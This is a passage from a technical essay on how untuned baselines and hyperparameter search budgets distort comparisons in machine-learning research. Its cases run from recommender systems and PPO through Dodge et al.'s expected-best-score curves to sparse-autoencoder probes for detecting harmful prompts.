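The seventh method, Mult-VAE, was 10% to 20% better than the best of the simple baselines. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues then tuned a stronger baseline, a linear model from 2011 called SLIM. Mult-VAE was at most 5% better than SLIM, and on some measures it was no better. On Netflix data, Mult-VAE retrieved 26.3% of the relevant films in its first 20 suggestions, against 25.5% for SLIM. The two were practically equal on NDCG, a score that gives more credit for putting relevant items near the top.

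Tuning does not explain all the lost gains. On the training and test split of the MovieLens data published by SpectralCF's inventors, the method retrieved 50% more of the relevant films than the best baseline. But that test set contained far more of the most popular films than a random split would produce. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split the data at random, SpectralCF did no better than recommending the most popular films to everyone. The code for two other methods used the test score to choose when to stop training, which is a form of leakage.

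One of those two, NeuMF, had become a standard baseline for later papers, but it was worse than two of the simple methods on one dataset and worse than SLIM on another. A new network that beats NeuMF may therefore still be worse than a linear model years older. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a longer follow-up, covered 12 reproducible neural methods, and simple methods could beat 11 of them.

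### Metric learning

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that users can search for pictures like a given one. Papers in the field had claimed to more than double the accuracy of ten-year-old methods. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that many of the comparisons changed several things at once. A widely cited 2017 paper used a network called ResNet50 for its method, while its competitors had used the older GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 matches 43.5% of car photographs to another photograph of the same car model, compared with 33.9% for GoogleNet, so the new method started almost ten points ahead.

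Small unreported choices also affected the results. The code for a 2019 paper froze some of the network's parameters, which the paper didn't mention. The method's inventors said this added two points on a dataset of bird photographs. Most papers also had no validation set, and researchers instead checked the test score at intervals during training and reported the highest.

Musgrave and colleagues trained every method on the same network. They chose hyperparameters by cross-validation, which holds out different parts of the training data in turn, and used a program that picked new settings based on the results of earlier trials. Most methods then performed about equally well, and the team called the improvement over the years "marginal at best". Roth and colleagues, who re-examined the methods at the same time, searched only a small grid around each paper's recommended values. Musgrave and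 colleagues say the methods performed about equally well in their own tests because they searched more widely.

### PPO's lead over TRPO

The reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO, which laboratories later used for RLHF, owes some of its early reputation to a comparison with its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO). Both algorithms try to prevent a single update from changing an agent's behaviour too much. TRPO sets an explicit limit on the average change. PPO looks at the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an action:

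ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

where s is the situation and a the action. It then maximizes the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

A measures how much better the action turned out than expected, and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If the action was good, the agent gains nothing by raising the action's probability further once ρ exceeds 1 + ε. Most people attributed PPO's better scores to this clipping.

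In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) read OpenAI's standard PPO code and found nine further differences from TRPO that the PPO paper described barely or not at all. For instance, the code rescaled rewards, normalized the agent's observations, and sometimes lowered the learning rate during training. None of these additions depends on clipping, so a programmer could add any of them to TRPO.

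To separate the two explanations, the team wrote a version of PPO that kept the clipping but left out the additions, and a version of TRPO that included the additions. They trained at least 80 agents for each score. The additions affected scores much more than the choice between PPO and TRPO did, and they accounted for most of PPO's lead. In a separate test, the team tried all 16 combinations of four additions on two simulated walking tasks, retuning the learning rate each time. PPO reached its best scores only with reward scaling, a falling learning rate and particular starting weights.

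Their analysis also shows why clipping restrains the agent only weakly. Every update starts from the old behaviour, where ρ is exactly 1, so clipping doesn't affect the first step, which can overshoot the limit. Beyond the limit, the clipped term has a gradient of zero, so it doesn't push ρ back. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid, ρ repeatedly went outside the permitted range, both with and without the additions.

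Choosing PPO for its scores wasn't a mistake, because the code people downloaded did outperform TRPO. But a researcher who concluded that clipping was the important idea, and built the next algorithm around it, was relying on a comparison that didn't isolate the effect of clipping.

### Why the old method gets less tuning

Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021), in *Tune It or Don't Use It*, provide some of the most direct evidence on which methods get tuned. They re-tested eight methods for classifying images after training on very few examples. The baseline was an ordinary network trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. They used six datasets, from birds to medieval handwriting, mostly with about 50 training images per class. Every method got 100 tuning trials on four of the datasets and 250 on the other two, and the team trained each winning configuration ten times.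 The baseline averaged 67.9% accuracy, and only one of the eight methods, Harmonic Networks, did better, at 68.7%.

The team also compared its scores with the published ones in three cases with similar set-ups. The table gives accuracies in percent and gains in percentage points. The gains are calculated from the team's figures by subtraction, and those in the fourth column are approximate.

| Method and dataset | Published baseline | Re-tuned baseline | Published gain | Gain after re-tuning |
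|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Hybrid Networks, CIFAR-10 | 46.5 | 58.2 | about 8 | −4.0 |
| Harmonic Networks, CIFAR-10 | 52.2 | 58.2 | about 6 | −1.7 |
| Full Convolution, ImageNet | 26.4 | 45.0 | about 5 | −8.4 |

The baselines' scores rose by 6 to 18 points. The new methods' scores changed much less. Two fell, by half a point and two points, and one rose by about five. The two scores probably fell because Brigato and colleagues tested on a slightly harder version of CIFAR-10. The inventors had evidently found close to the best settings for their own methods but not for the baseline.

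The published baselines most likely scored low because they were left at default settings. On the CIFAR-10 task, Brigato and colleagues got about 46% accuracy with a typical default learning rate and weight decay, almost exactly the same as the lowest published baseline. The best combination gave 58%. The defaults come from work on much larger datasets, and a network trained on only 500 images needs a stronger penalty on large weights.

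A researcher can undertune a baseline without being dishonest. While developing a method, the researcher runs it repeatedly to find bugs and try variants, and learns about good settings each time. The baseline works straight away, so the researcher may run it once with its default settings or copy its score from an earlier paper. Melis and colleagues' RHN and Brigato and colleagues' three cases fit this pattern.

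Publication then makes the bias worse. Suppose ten groups each try a change that has no effect, on a benchmark where scores vary by about a point between seeds. About five will see a gain by luck. If those five write papers and the others move on, readers will see five successes and no failures. Kapoor and colleagues note that machine-learning research has this publication bias, and that findings that fail to replicate are cited more than those that replicate. A published method may then become the next baseline, as NeuMF did.

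### The Well

Researchers are still comparing new methods with untuned baselines. The Well, released in 2024, is a 15-terabyte collection of physics simulations used to train networks to predict how a fluid or other physical system will develop. Its creators published scores for four networks as examples, after almost no tuning and with each run limited to 12 hours. Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) complain in *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* that later work has treated these scores as if they came from fully tuned models.

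Two of the four networks were versions of the Fourier neural operator (FNO), which breaks the state of the system down into waves of different lengths and learns how to change the longer ones. Pincha and colleagues tuned the more compact version, TFNO, trying a few dozen configurations per task under the same 12-hour limit. They also made its task harder by giving it only the current state of the system, while the published models had received up to four recent states. The tuned TFNO still had a lower error than both published versions on 15 of 17 tasks. On planetary flows, the published TFNO's error was 27 times as high as the tuned one's.

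The largest gap was on a simulation of a fluid instability, where the error fell by a factor of at least 75. A model that always predicts the average gets an error of 1 on this scale. All four published networks had errors above 10, and the tuned TFNO had 0.13. A new method could have beaten every published baseline on this task by always predicting the average, and anyone who knew the scale could have noticed the problem without running an experiment.

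Pincha and colleagues say that their results do not show the FNO to be better than other designs. Their tuned network had a lower error than all four published baselines on ten of the tasks, but two of those baselines were convolutional networks that nobody had tuned either. They ran each chosen configuration with only one seed, and seven of the 17 runs were still improving when they reached the time limit. When they raised the limit to 36 hours on one task, the search selected a larger network and the error fell by a further factor of 4.7. They therefore ask other researchers not to use the new scores as targets.

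Anima Anandkumar, a co-author of the paper, helped invent the FNO. Her team makes much the same complaint as defenders of a failed method do. It supports the critics here only because others used the FNO as the baseline.

### When the new method is the untuned one

Tuning can also help newer methods. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights, and the usual choice for large networks is AdamW, a variant of Adam. Several recent optimizers are meant to work without a learning rate, which would remove the most troublesome hyperparameter. In *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025), Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a group of them on eight training tasks involving images, text, speech and other data. Each optimizer had to use the same settings for all eight tasks.

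The new optimizers did poorly compared with AdamW and its close relative NadamW when run with the default settings from their own papers. Kasimbeg and colleagues then searched for better settings for each one. Some improved a great deal, and the best ended up only slightly behind NadamW, which had been tuned with a similar search. Others had no settings that worked well on all the tasks.

If the team had stopped after the first test, the new optimizers' inventors could have blamed the settings. They would have been right that the settings exaggerated the gap for some of the optimizers, but not for others. Even the optimizers that improved did not clearly beat the old method, so a complaint about tuning can be valid without changing which method performs best.

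These results also qualify what Brigato and colleagues found. A new method's published settings may be nearly ideal on the datasets its inventors used but poor on others.

### Complaints about the re-tests

Most of the re-tests are open to the same objections as the experiments they check. Brigato and colleagues tested eight methods, but ran one of them, Dual Selective Kernel Networks, without its three special loss functions because they could not work out from the published description how to implement them. Its score of 64.6% is therefore weak evidence about the complete method, and its inventor could fairly reply that the team had not run it properly. The team also decided how many trials to allow and how long to train after preliminary runs with the baseline. These choices may have suited the baseline better than the other methods.

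Melis and colleagues could give their models only about a tenth of the training that the RHN had originally received on Enwik8, a collection of Wikipedia text that models predict character by character. Their larger RHN scored 1.30, worse than the published 1.27 (lower is better). It tied with their LSTM, but the tie is evidence only about short training runs, so it doesn't show that the RHN's published lead was false.

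Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned their baselines but did not re-tune most of the neural methods. This was reasonable, because they used the same code and data for which the methods' inventors had reported their best settings. But they compared each neural method with several tuned baselines, and the best of several scores is partly due to luck. That may explain why a neural method lost by a fraction of a point, but not why one lost to a list of the most popular items.

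The GAN comparison used fairly small images and a single network architecture that none of the variants was originally designed for. Lucic and colleagues acknowledge that larger images and networks might produce larger differences. They also chose the best checkpoint from each training run by its FID on the test images, so all seven variants look somewhat better than they should.

A baseline can also be too strong, if its strength is specific to one benchmark. Lucic and colleagues point out that researchers have been tuning some popular models for years, which may make it unfair to compare a new model with them. NAS, a design that a search program selected for its performance on Penn Treebank, may be an example. It nearly equalled the tuned LSTM on that benchmark but was 3.9 points behind on Wikitext-2. Melis and colleagues suspected overfitting but said they would need to test deeper versions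 to be sure. A researcher who used NAS as the baseline on Penn Treebank might reject a new design that would have beaten it on other text.

The fields that have been re-tested may also be unrepresentative, because people tend to re-test claims they already doubt, and confirming that an advance was real makes a less exciting paper. The recommender study is less exposed to this problem because it considered every relevant paper from its four conferences, but the team could test only seven of the 18. Nobody knows what share of all claimed improvements would remain if the baselines were tuned as carefully as the new methods.

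### What a first win is worth

The size of the tuning effect matters more here than how often gains disappear. In Brigato and colleagues' three cases, tuning added 6 to 18 points to the baseline, while the published gains had been about 5 to 8. On Penn Treebank, the new designs beat the best earlier LSTM of similar size by about 4 to 5 points, but tuning the LSTM improved it by more than 10. When an afternoon of tuning could plausibly close the gap, a first positive result shows that the new method works but gives little reason to think it works better than the old one. The gain is more credible if the researchers tuned the baseline on the same dataset, and more credible still if someone with no stake in the new method did the tuning.

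Interpretability research can have the same problem. At least one apparent gain for sparse autoencoders vanished when researchers compared them with a better probe that used attention to combine information from a whole text. Interpretability methods are newer than most of those above, and many have had only one or two outside tests, so their first reported gains probably deserve at least as much skepticism.

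The record doesn't show that any particular method fails. Harmonic Networks' published gain of about 6 points on CIFAR-10 was badly inflated, and became a loss of 1.7 points against a tuned baseline. A critic who looked only at that dataset would have dismissed the method, but it beat the tuned baseline on four of the other five datasets, by 0.8 to 3.2 points, and had the best average of all the methods, slightly above the baseline's.

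When tuning the baseline removes a method's gain, the two usually perform about equally well. People may still prefer the method for other reasons (a sparse autoencoder, for example, needs no labels), but those are separate claims from the one about accuracy and need their own tests.

The record also helps in judging whether poor settings explain a method's failure. Inventors usually tune their own methods well on their own data, so this explanation is weak if they ran the failed experiment themselves. It deserves a proper test if outsiders applied the published settings to a new model or dataset, as Kasimbeg and colleagues first did with the optimizers. The critics then have to tune both methods on the new data, which may take far more work than the failed experiment did.

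## The case that no comparison stands without a stated tuning budget

The case for stating a tuning budget is that a method's result depends on how many settings the experimenter tried and where they looked, so "A beats B" is incomplete without that information. "A beats B after 10 trials each, over these ranges" is a claim that other people can check, and it can be true even if B beats A after 50. This view rejects an assumption shared by defenders who ask for more tuning and critics who re-tune the baseline, which is that each method has a proper score that appears once somebody has tuned it well enough.

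Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) argue for this view in language processing in *Show Your Work*. They call a comparison reproducible if two groups with different implementations would reach the same conclusion about which method is better, but that conclusion often depends on how much computation each group used. None of the fifty papers they sampled at random from a 2018 conference reported all the details they recommend.

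### The expected best score

Their main proposal is a curve showing how good a result to expect from a given number of trials. Suppose a researcher has tried N settings, picked at random, and put the validation scores in rising order, v₁ to v_N. Someone else now has time for only n trials and will keep the best. The best of n scores is at most v only if all n of them are, and since the trials are independent, the probability of that is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. The observed scores give an estimate of P(V ≤ vᵢ), namely i/N. The probability that the best score is exactly vᵢ is then (i/N)ⁿ − ((i−1)/N)ⁿ, and the expected best score is

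E(n) = Σ vᵢ [ (i/N)ⁿ − ((i−1)/N)ⁿ ]

In an invented example, five trials of a baseline score 0.60, 0.62, 0.64, 0.70 and 0.80, and five trials of a new method score 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72. For n = 1, the formula gives the average of each method's scores. For n = 5, it gives the baseline's top score a weight of 1 − (4/5)⁵, or about 0.67, and its lowest score almost none.

| Trials | Baseline | New method |
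|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.672 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.710 | 0.708 |
| 3 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| 5 | 0.762 | 0.716 |

The new method leads with one trial, the two are nearly tied with two, and the baseline leads with three or more. A researcher who ran each method once and another who ran each five times could publish opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Plotting the curve requires no extra runs, because it uses scores the researcher already has from tuning and would normally throw away.

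Dodge and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with real classifiers. They ran 50 random trials each of a simple linear method (logistic regression) and a convolutional neural network on sorting film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of fewer than 10 trials, and the network did better with larger ones.

Dodge and colleagues then examined a 2019 finding about ELMo, a system that gives each word a vector that depends on the surrounding text. The finding was that classifiers work better if ELMo's weights stay frozen while the classifier trains. They found that this held with between about six hours and a day of computing. With ten days, training ELMo's weights too worked better, and with under two hours, an older set of word vectors worked better than ELMo. A reader would therefore have needed to know the computing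 budget to use the 2019 finding.

The curve can also be used in reverse, to estimate how much tuning a published score required. For one paper, the estimate was about 18 days on a single graphics processor, which the paper hadn't reported. In another, the baselines appeared to have had too small a tuning budget.

The formula assumes that trials are independent random draws. Most people who tune by hand look at each result before choosing the next setting, so it doesn't describe what they do. It also leaves out the trials that a method's inventor ran while developing it, which people rarely record, and it doesn't cover budgets larger than N.

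### An estimate that runs low

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, supported the aim but proved that the formula underestimates the expected best score on average whenever n is more than 1 and the scores vary. The formula treats the observed scores as the only possible ones and draws from them with replacement. Because scores can repeat, five draws from the baseline's five scores miss 0.80 about 33% of the time.

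Their alternative takes every possible set of n different trials and averages the best score in each:

U(n) = Σ vᵢ C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. In the invented example, this puts the baseline ahead by 0.720 to 0.710 with two trials and by 0.80 to 0.72 with five. The order is the same as before, but the lead at five trials is 0.08 instead of 0.046.

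At five trials, the bias takes 0.038 off the baseline but only 0.004 off the new method, because the baseline's scores are more spread out. Methods with widely spread scores gain a lot from tuning, so the formula tends to understate the benefit of tuning most for the methods that gain most from it. Tang and colleagues found a case in which this changed the ranking. They simulated searches based on real results for two document classifiers, a plainer network and an LSTM that was hard to tune but eventually better. With 25 observed trials, the average estimate put the plainer network ahead at budgets of 20 to 25 trials, when the LSTM was actually ahead.

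They also tested the bootstrap, the usual method for putting error bars on such estimates, which resamples the observed scores many times. At a budget of 20, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time contained it only about 70% of the time, even with 50 observed trials.

The corrected formula removes the bias, but its estimate is still noisy. At n = N it returns the best score observed, so the baseline's 0.80 still comes from a single trial that may have had a lucky seed. A researcher needs many more than 20 trials to say with any confidence what 20 trials will achieve, so this standard is more demanding than it first appears.

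### Ranking optimizers by budget

Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, applied the idea to a long-running argument about optimizers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for all of a network's weights, while adaptive optimizers such as Adam adjust the step size for each weight. In 2017, Wilson and colleagues reported that adaptive optimizers were no easier to tune than SGD and often gave worse results.

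Teja S and colleagues define an optimizer as a rule for updating the weights together with a probability distribution from which to draw its hyperparameters, so comparing optimizers also tests their search ranges. The inventors of SGD and Adam hadn't supplied full distributions, so the team estimated them. They ran random searches over wide ranges on a standard set of tasks, kept the settings that came within 20% of the best result, and fitted a distribution to those. Then they compared the optimizers on nine tasks at several tuning budgets.

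At every tuning budget, Adam with a tuned learning rate and defaults for everything else was the most likely to give the best result. Averaged over the tasks, the SGD variants were about 20% behind it at small budgets and 10% behind at large ones. Tuning all four of Adam's hyperparameters did poorly at small budgets but came within 2% to 3% of tuning only the learning rate at large ones. On the classification tasks, tuning the extra hyperparameters started to help only after more than 16 trials.

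Rankings therefore don't always change with the tuning budget. When one method leads at every budget, as Adam did here on average, someone defending a rival method can't blame the number of trials and has to dispute the search ranges instead.

Teja S and colleagues call their protocol "entirely free of arbitrary human choices that bias benchmarking", which is too strong. They chose the 20% cut-off, the initial wide ranges and the shapes of the distributions, and they set the range for one of the SGD hyperparameters by hand. They fitted the distributions on mostly the same tasks they used for the comparison, and they left the computation used for fitting out of the scores, reasoning that other people can reuse the distributions. Adam's default settings also come from trials that other people had already run, so a budget of one trial for Adam understates the tuning behind it.

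### The luck of a single search

Two researchers can search the same ranges with the same number of trials and still end up with different settings, because the search is random. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much this matters on five tasks, ranging from image classification to predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. They repeated each search 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search, and held everything else fixed. On average, the final scores varied about as much as they did when the team changed only the network's starting weights. The scores varied most when the team changed which examples went into the training data.

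Most researchers tune once and then retrain the winning configuration with several seeds. If the k retrained models have scores with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of their mean is

σ²/k + ((k−1)/k) ρσ²

As k grows, the first term shrinks, but the second approaches ρσ². The scores are correlated because all k models share the good or bad luck of the same search, so more seeds can't make up for an unlucky one. On the task where varying only the starting weights helped most, retraining even a large number of models gave no more information than repeating the full tuning and training twice would have.

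A complete repetition of an experiment includes a new hyperparameter search. With 200 trials per search, 100 complete repetitions take 20,000 training runs, while tuning once and retraining 100 times takes 300. Bouthillier and colleagues measured 1,070 hours for the first method and 21 for the second. As a compromise, they tune once but vary everything else on each run, including the data split and the order of the examples. This was the best of the options that needed less compute, although on some tasks it was still only as good as a couple of complete repetitions.

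They also simulated how often different comparisons go wrong. Comparing one run of each method missed about 75% of the improvements that were large enough to matter, and reported a nonexistent improvement about 10% of the time. They propose pairing runs of methods A and B and counting how often A wins. They would call A better only if it wins significantly more than half the time and the data are consistent with its winning at least 75% of the time. This test missed about 30% of the real improvements and gave false alarms about 5% of the time.

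The 75% figure gives defenders of failed methods some support. Someone who ran a new method and its baseline once each would usually see no gain even if the method was better.

### Choosing the range and choosing the winner

Even if an experimenter states the tuning budget, runs plenty of seeds and reports everything honestly, the choice of hyperparameter values to try may still determine which method wins. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained an LSTM on Wikitext-2 with two variants of SGD, Nesterov and Heavy Ball. Nesterov won when they tried learning rates of 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40, but Heavy Ball won when they tried only 10, 20, 30 and 40, although either list would look normal in a paper. The first list contains every value in the second, so Nesterov's win must have come from a value that the second left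 out.

Cooper and colleagues' other example, which *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* reprints, is about Adam. They reproduced an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which SGD beat Adam at classifying images, then made the difference disappear by also tuning a constant called ε. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its gradients, plus ε, which is normally tiny and prevents division by zero. If ε is enormous, the divisor is nearly the same for every weight and Adam behaves much like Heavy Ball. Cooper and colleagues knew this before they started, so they were sure that tuning ε would work. They remark that a narrower claim, about Adam with a small ε, might have held up.

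To study the problem in general, they describe a procedure for drawing conclusions as a set of hyperparameter searches together with a rule that turns the records of those searches into conclusions. They call the settings of the search itself, such as the spacing of a grid, hyper-hyperparameters. Then they borrow an evil demon from Descartes. The demon can run any searches it likes, with any hyper-hyperparameters and seeds, and throw away any records it doesn't want us to see. Two symbols describe what it can achieve:

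- Bp means that the rule concludes p, for example that Nesterov beats Heavy Ball.
- ◇ₜφ means that the demon has a strategy that is certain to make φ true and takes time t or less on average.

A procedure is t-non-deceptive if, for every claim p,

¬(◇ₜBp ∧ ◇ₜB¬p)

In words, the demon can't have both a strategy that leads us to conclude p and another that leads us to conclude the opposite, each within the time t. The two experiments show by example that ordinary grid search fails this condition. What Cooper and colleagues prove in general is that a defence always exists. Take any ordinary rule B and replace it with a more sceptical one, B*:

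B*p ≡ Bp ∧ ¬◇ₜB¬p

The sceptic concludes p only if the ordinary rule yields p and the demon could not have made that rule yield not-p. So if the demon can lead the sceptic to p, none of its strategies can make the ordinary rule yield not-p. The sceptic concludes not-p only if the ordinary rule yields it, so the demon can't also lead the sceptic to not-p.

The proof guarantees that the sceptic's conclusions are consistent, not that they are true, and the sceptic achieves this consistency by often concluding nothing. Because no one can check every strategy a demon might use, Cooper and colleagues also give a version for random search that people could run. The researcher runs K × R trials, divides them into R groups of K, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it separately. A demon can still rerun the search until it gets the answer it wants, but each attempt succeeds only if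 all R groups support that answer.

This works only if the permitted search distributions are similar. The theorem assumes that no permitted distribution makes any set of hyperparameters more than e^γ times as likely as another permitted distribution does. Over a group of K trials, switching distributions can then change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(γK). Under that assumption, the procedure is t-non-deceptive if

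R ≥ √( t e^(γK) / K )

Against a demon whose time budget is 10,000 trials, an honest researcher using groups of 20 needs only 61 groups, or 1,220 trials, if the distributions can differ by about 10% (γ = 0.1). If they can differ by a factor of 2.7 (γ = 1), the researcher needs almost 10 million trials. If one permitted range contains values that another excludes, no γ is large enough and the theorem doesn't apply. Disputes about ranges are usually of this last kind, as in the Nesterov and Adam examples, so the theorem is better at protecting against luck and small adjustments than at settling such disputes.

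Cooper and colleagues tried a looser form of the defence on the Adam experiment. They moved the range for ε upwards until Adam began to do worse, and settled on 10¹⁰ to 10¹². They ran 200 random trials for each optimizer, then drew 10,000 small samples from the results and recorded which conclusion the majority of each sample supported. About 79% of the samples went against the claim that SGD beats Adam. A researcher who requires 75% agreement would therefore reject the claim, but with a threshold of 80% they would draw no conclusion.

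### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins described a more basic obstacle in *Changing Order* (1985). Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves with a large aluminium bar. Other groups built detectors and mostly found nothing. The natural way to judge a detector is to check whether it gets the right result, but the right result depended on whether there were waves strong enough to detect, which was the point in dispute. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. He argued that experiments alone could not break it and that the physicists' judgements of one another's competence helped to end the argument.

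Allan Franklin, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, replied that calibration breaks the circle, because you can test a detector on a signal you produced yourself. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into the bars, and their analysis picked up the pulses better than Weber's did. Weber answered that real waves might have a different shape from the pulses. Franklin thought that the calibration, along with other evidence such as an error in one of Weber's computer programs, gave the critics good reasons to reject Weber's results. Collins answered that calibration assumes the artificial signal is enough like the unknown one. Physicists made the first accepted detection in 2015, with a very different and far more sensitive instrument.

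The regress fits tuning even better than physics. An engineer can learn something about a detector by inspecting its parts, but the main sign that a method is well tuned is a good score. If PPO loses to DPO, PPO's supporters can take the low score as proof of poor tuning, while DPO's supporters can take it as the correct result.

Franklin's reply works well against the complaint about bugs. If a critic's code reproduces a result that everybody accepts, such as solving a very easy task, the code is much less likely to contain a gross error. But this check only works if the error would change that result. The faulty ROME code did almost perfectly on the standard test of single edits, so calibrating on that test would not have revealed the fault.

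Calibration helps less with settings, because they don't transfer reliably. A critic could have calibrated Melis and colleagues' one-layer LSTM on Penn Treebank, found nothing wrong, and still run it badly on Wikitext-2 by using the same settings. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried to find settings that work everywhere, but they chose and scored them on the same eight tasks, so their results don't show how well those settings would do on a ninth. Collins's objection therefore has some force here, though a fairly clear remedy is to calibrate on several known cases that are as similar as possible to the disputed one.

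There may be no way to judge whether a method was tuned competently without relying on its score. A stated budget can be checked independently. If a paper reports trying 50 random settings from given ranges, anyone with the records can confirm this without knowing which method ought to win. But this only establishes that the experimenters did what they said, and they may have searched too little or in the wrong place.

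### Whose range, and at whose expense

Automatic search still requires people to judge which ranges to cover. Kasimbeg and colleagues observe that it replaces the problem of finding good settings with that of finding a good search space, which people still draw from "the mysterious well of expert intuition". *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* says that the usual choices rest on folklore.

Teja S and colleagues want inventors to publish a search distribution with each new optimizer, so that outsiders know what counts as running it properly. However, inventors could publish a narrow distribution that suits their own benchmarks, and an equal number of trials would then favour their method over a rival with a wide one. Cooper and colleagues suggest extending each range until performance starts to get worse. This rule is sensible and would have revealed the problem with ε, but it takes a lot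 of compute with five hyperparameters, especially since the best range for one may depend on the values of the others.

Researchers also have to choose a unit for the budget. Suppose a sparse autoencoder takes ten hours to train and a linear probe takes one minute. An equal budget could mean 20 trials each or 200 hours each, which would allow the probe 12,000 trials. Somebody who downloads an already trained autoencoder might reasonably leave its training time out of the budget. Teja S and colleagues counted trials, because the formula for the expected best score needs independent draws, and found that their conclusions held when they counted time. But the unit could easily decide the result when training times differ as much as the autoencoder's and the probe's.

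A defender who says a method needs more tuning is usually asking someone else to pay for the trials. If critics must always pay, a method that is expensive enough to train becomes almost impossible to refute, but if defenders must pay, a small group with a good idea may never be able to defend it. Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours for complete repetition on models that were small even in 2021. Few groups could afford to repeat the search even ten times for a large language model, so most claims about such models will rest on one search, with a budget set by whoever owned the computers.

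## Sparse autoencoder probes: whether better training closed the gap

In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team reported a well-known failure of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team had trained the SAEs itself, so nobody could blame the failure on outsiders who didn't know the method. The team still suspected poor training, so it retrained the SAEs and reran the test.

The method that failed was training probes on SAE latents. An SAE computes its latents from the model's activations, so they can't contain information the activations lack. An SAE probe can therefore outperform an ordinary linear probe only if the latents make the right pattern easier to learn. For example, if one or two latents represent harmful requests, a probe limited to a few latents might find them from a handful of examples. It might also ignore accidental quirks of the training data that an ordinary linear probe would pick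 up.

### Anthropic's slight advantage

At Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) found some support for this idea in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained both kinds of probe on synthetic prompts to recognize harmful requests about bioweapons. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

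On other synthetic prompts, the SAE probes did about as well as the linear probes or slightly better, but on a dataset labelled "human" the linear probes were slightly ahead. The SAE probes' clearest gain came on prompts that the team had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted into a computer encoding, where they scored 0.96 against the linear probes' 0.90.

Max-pooling and training the SAEs on extra biology text both helped the SAE probes. Max-pooling takes each latent's highest value across all the tokens in a prompt, instead of its value at the last token. The team asked readers to treat the findings like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

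### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a set of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The team combined some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, which are pieces of text intended to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. They also put some harmful-looking text inside innocent requests, such as a request to count its words.

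The main test used 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts, which differed systematically from the training prompts. They came from different datasets, and the team had held back two jailbreaks and two innocent requests from training.

A linear probe on layer 20 scored 1.0 on training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution. No single latent of the original SAEs could fit even the training data, but probes with about 20 latents could. Those probes did nearly perfectly on new prompts of the same kind but worse than the linear probe out of distribution. The team had expected the opposite from good SAEs.

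The linear probe scored 0.999, which left almost no room for an SAE probe to do better. Smith and colleagues had planned to treat a slightly lower score as encouraging if the SAE probe worked differently enough from the linear one, but the SAE probe continued to fall short.

The linear probe also had some help from the SAEs. While inspecting latents, the team noticed that one responded to question marks and was among the best at separating the two datasets, because only Alpaca contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned the same false cues and done worse on new data.

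### The missing chat data

DeepMind had published SAEs for the chat version of Gemma in its Gemma Scope collection. It trained them on the chat model's activations while the model read ordinary text formatted as user prompts, rather than real conversations. Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAEs had therefore missed concepts that matter mainly in chat.

They tried two repairs: training new SAEs from scratch on only chat data, and fine-tuning the existing SAEs on chat data. Both improved the SAE probes by about the same amount. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and the best single latent came close to that probe in some cases.

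The team then tried to close the rest of the gap. They matched the total number of training steps and started from SAEs for either the original or the chat version of the model. They also reset some latents at random, in case the existing ones were all in use and couldn't adapt to chat, and added the probe's training prompts to the SAE's training data. None of these changes made a clear difference, though the team warned that their measurements might be too noisy to show a small one.

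The diagnosis was partly right, since adding chat data helped. But anyone who blames the remaining gap on training has to identify a fault other than the missing chat data, the number of steps or a lack of free latents.

### Explaining the rest of the gap

Smith and colleagues listed four possible reasons the SAE probes performed poorly, and only two would mean the SAEs were badly trained.

| Explanation | Would better SAE training help? |
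|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts | No, even a perfect SAE would do poorly |
| It is a simple combination, but the latents capture those concepts messily | Yes |
| The dictionary lacks directions for some of those concepts | Yes |
| The dictionary represents misleading cues as well as it represents the real ones | Not by itself, because someone would have to remove the misleading latents |

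The team guessed that several of these were true at once. One of their experiments gives some evidence for missing directions. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which lets the probe draw on any number of latents. It did not match the ordinary probe, as it should have if the only problem were that harmful intent is spread over many latents.

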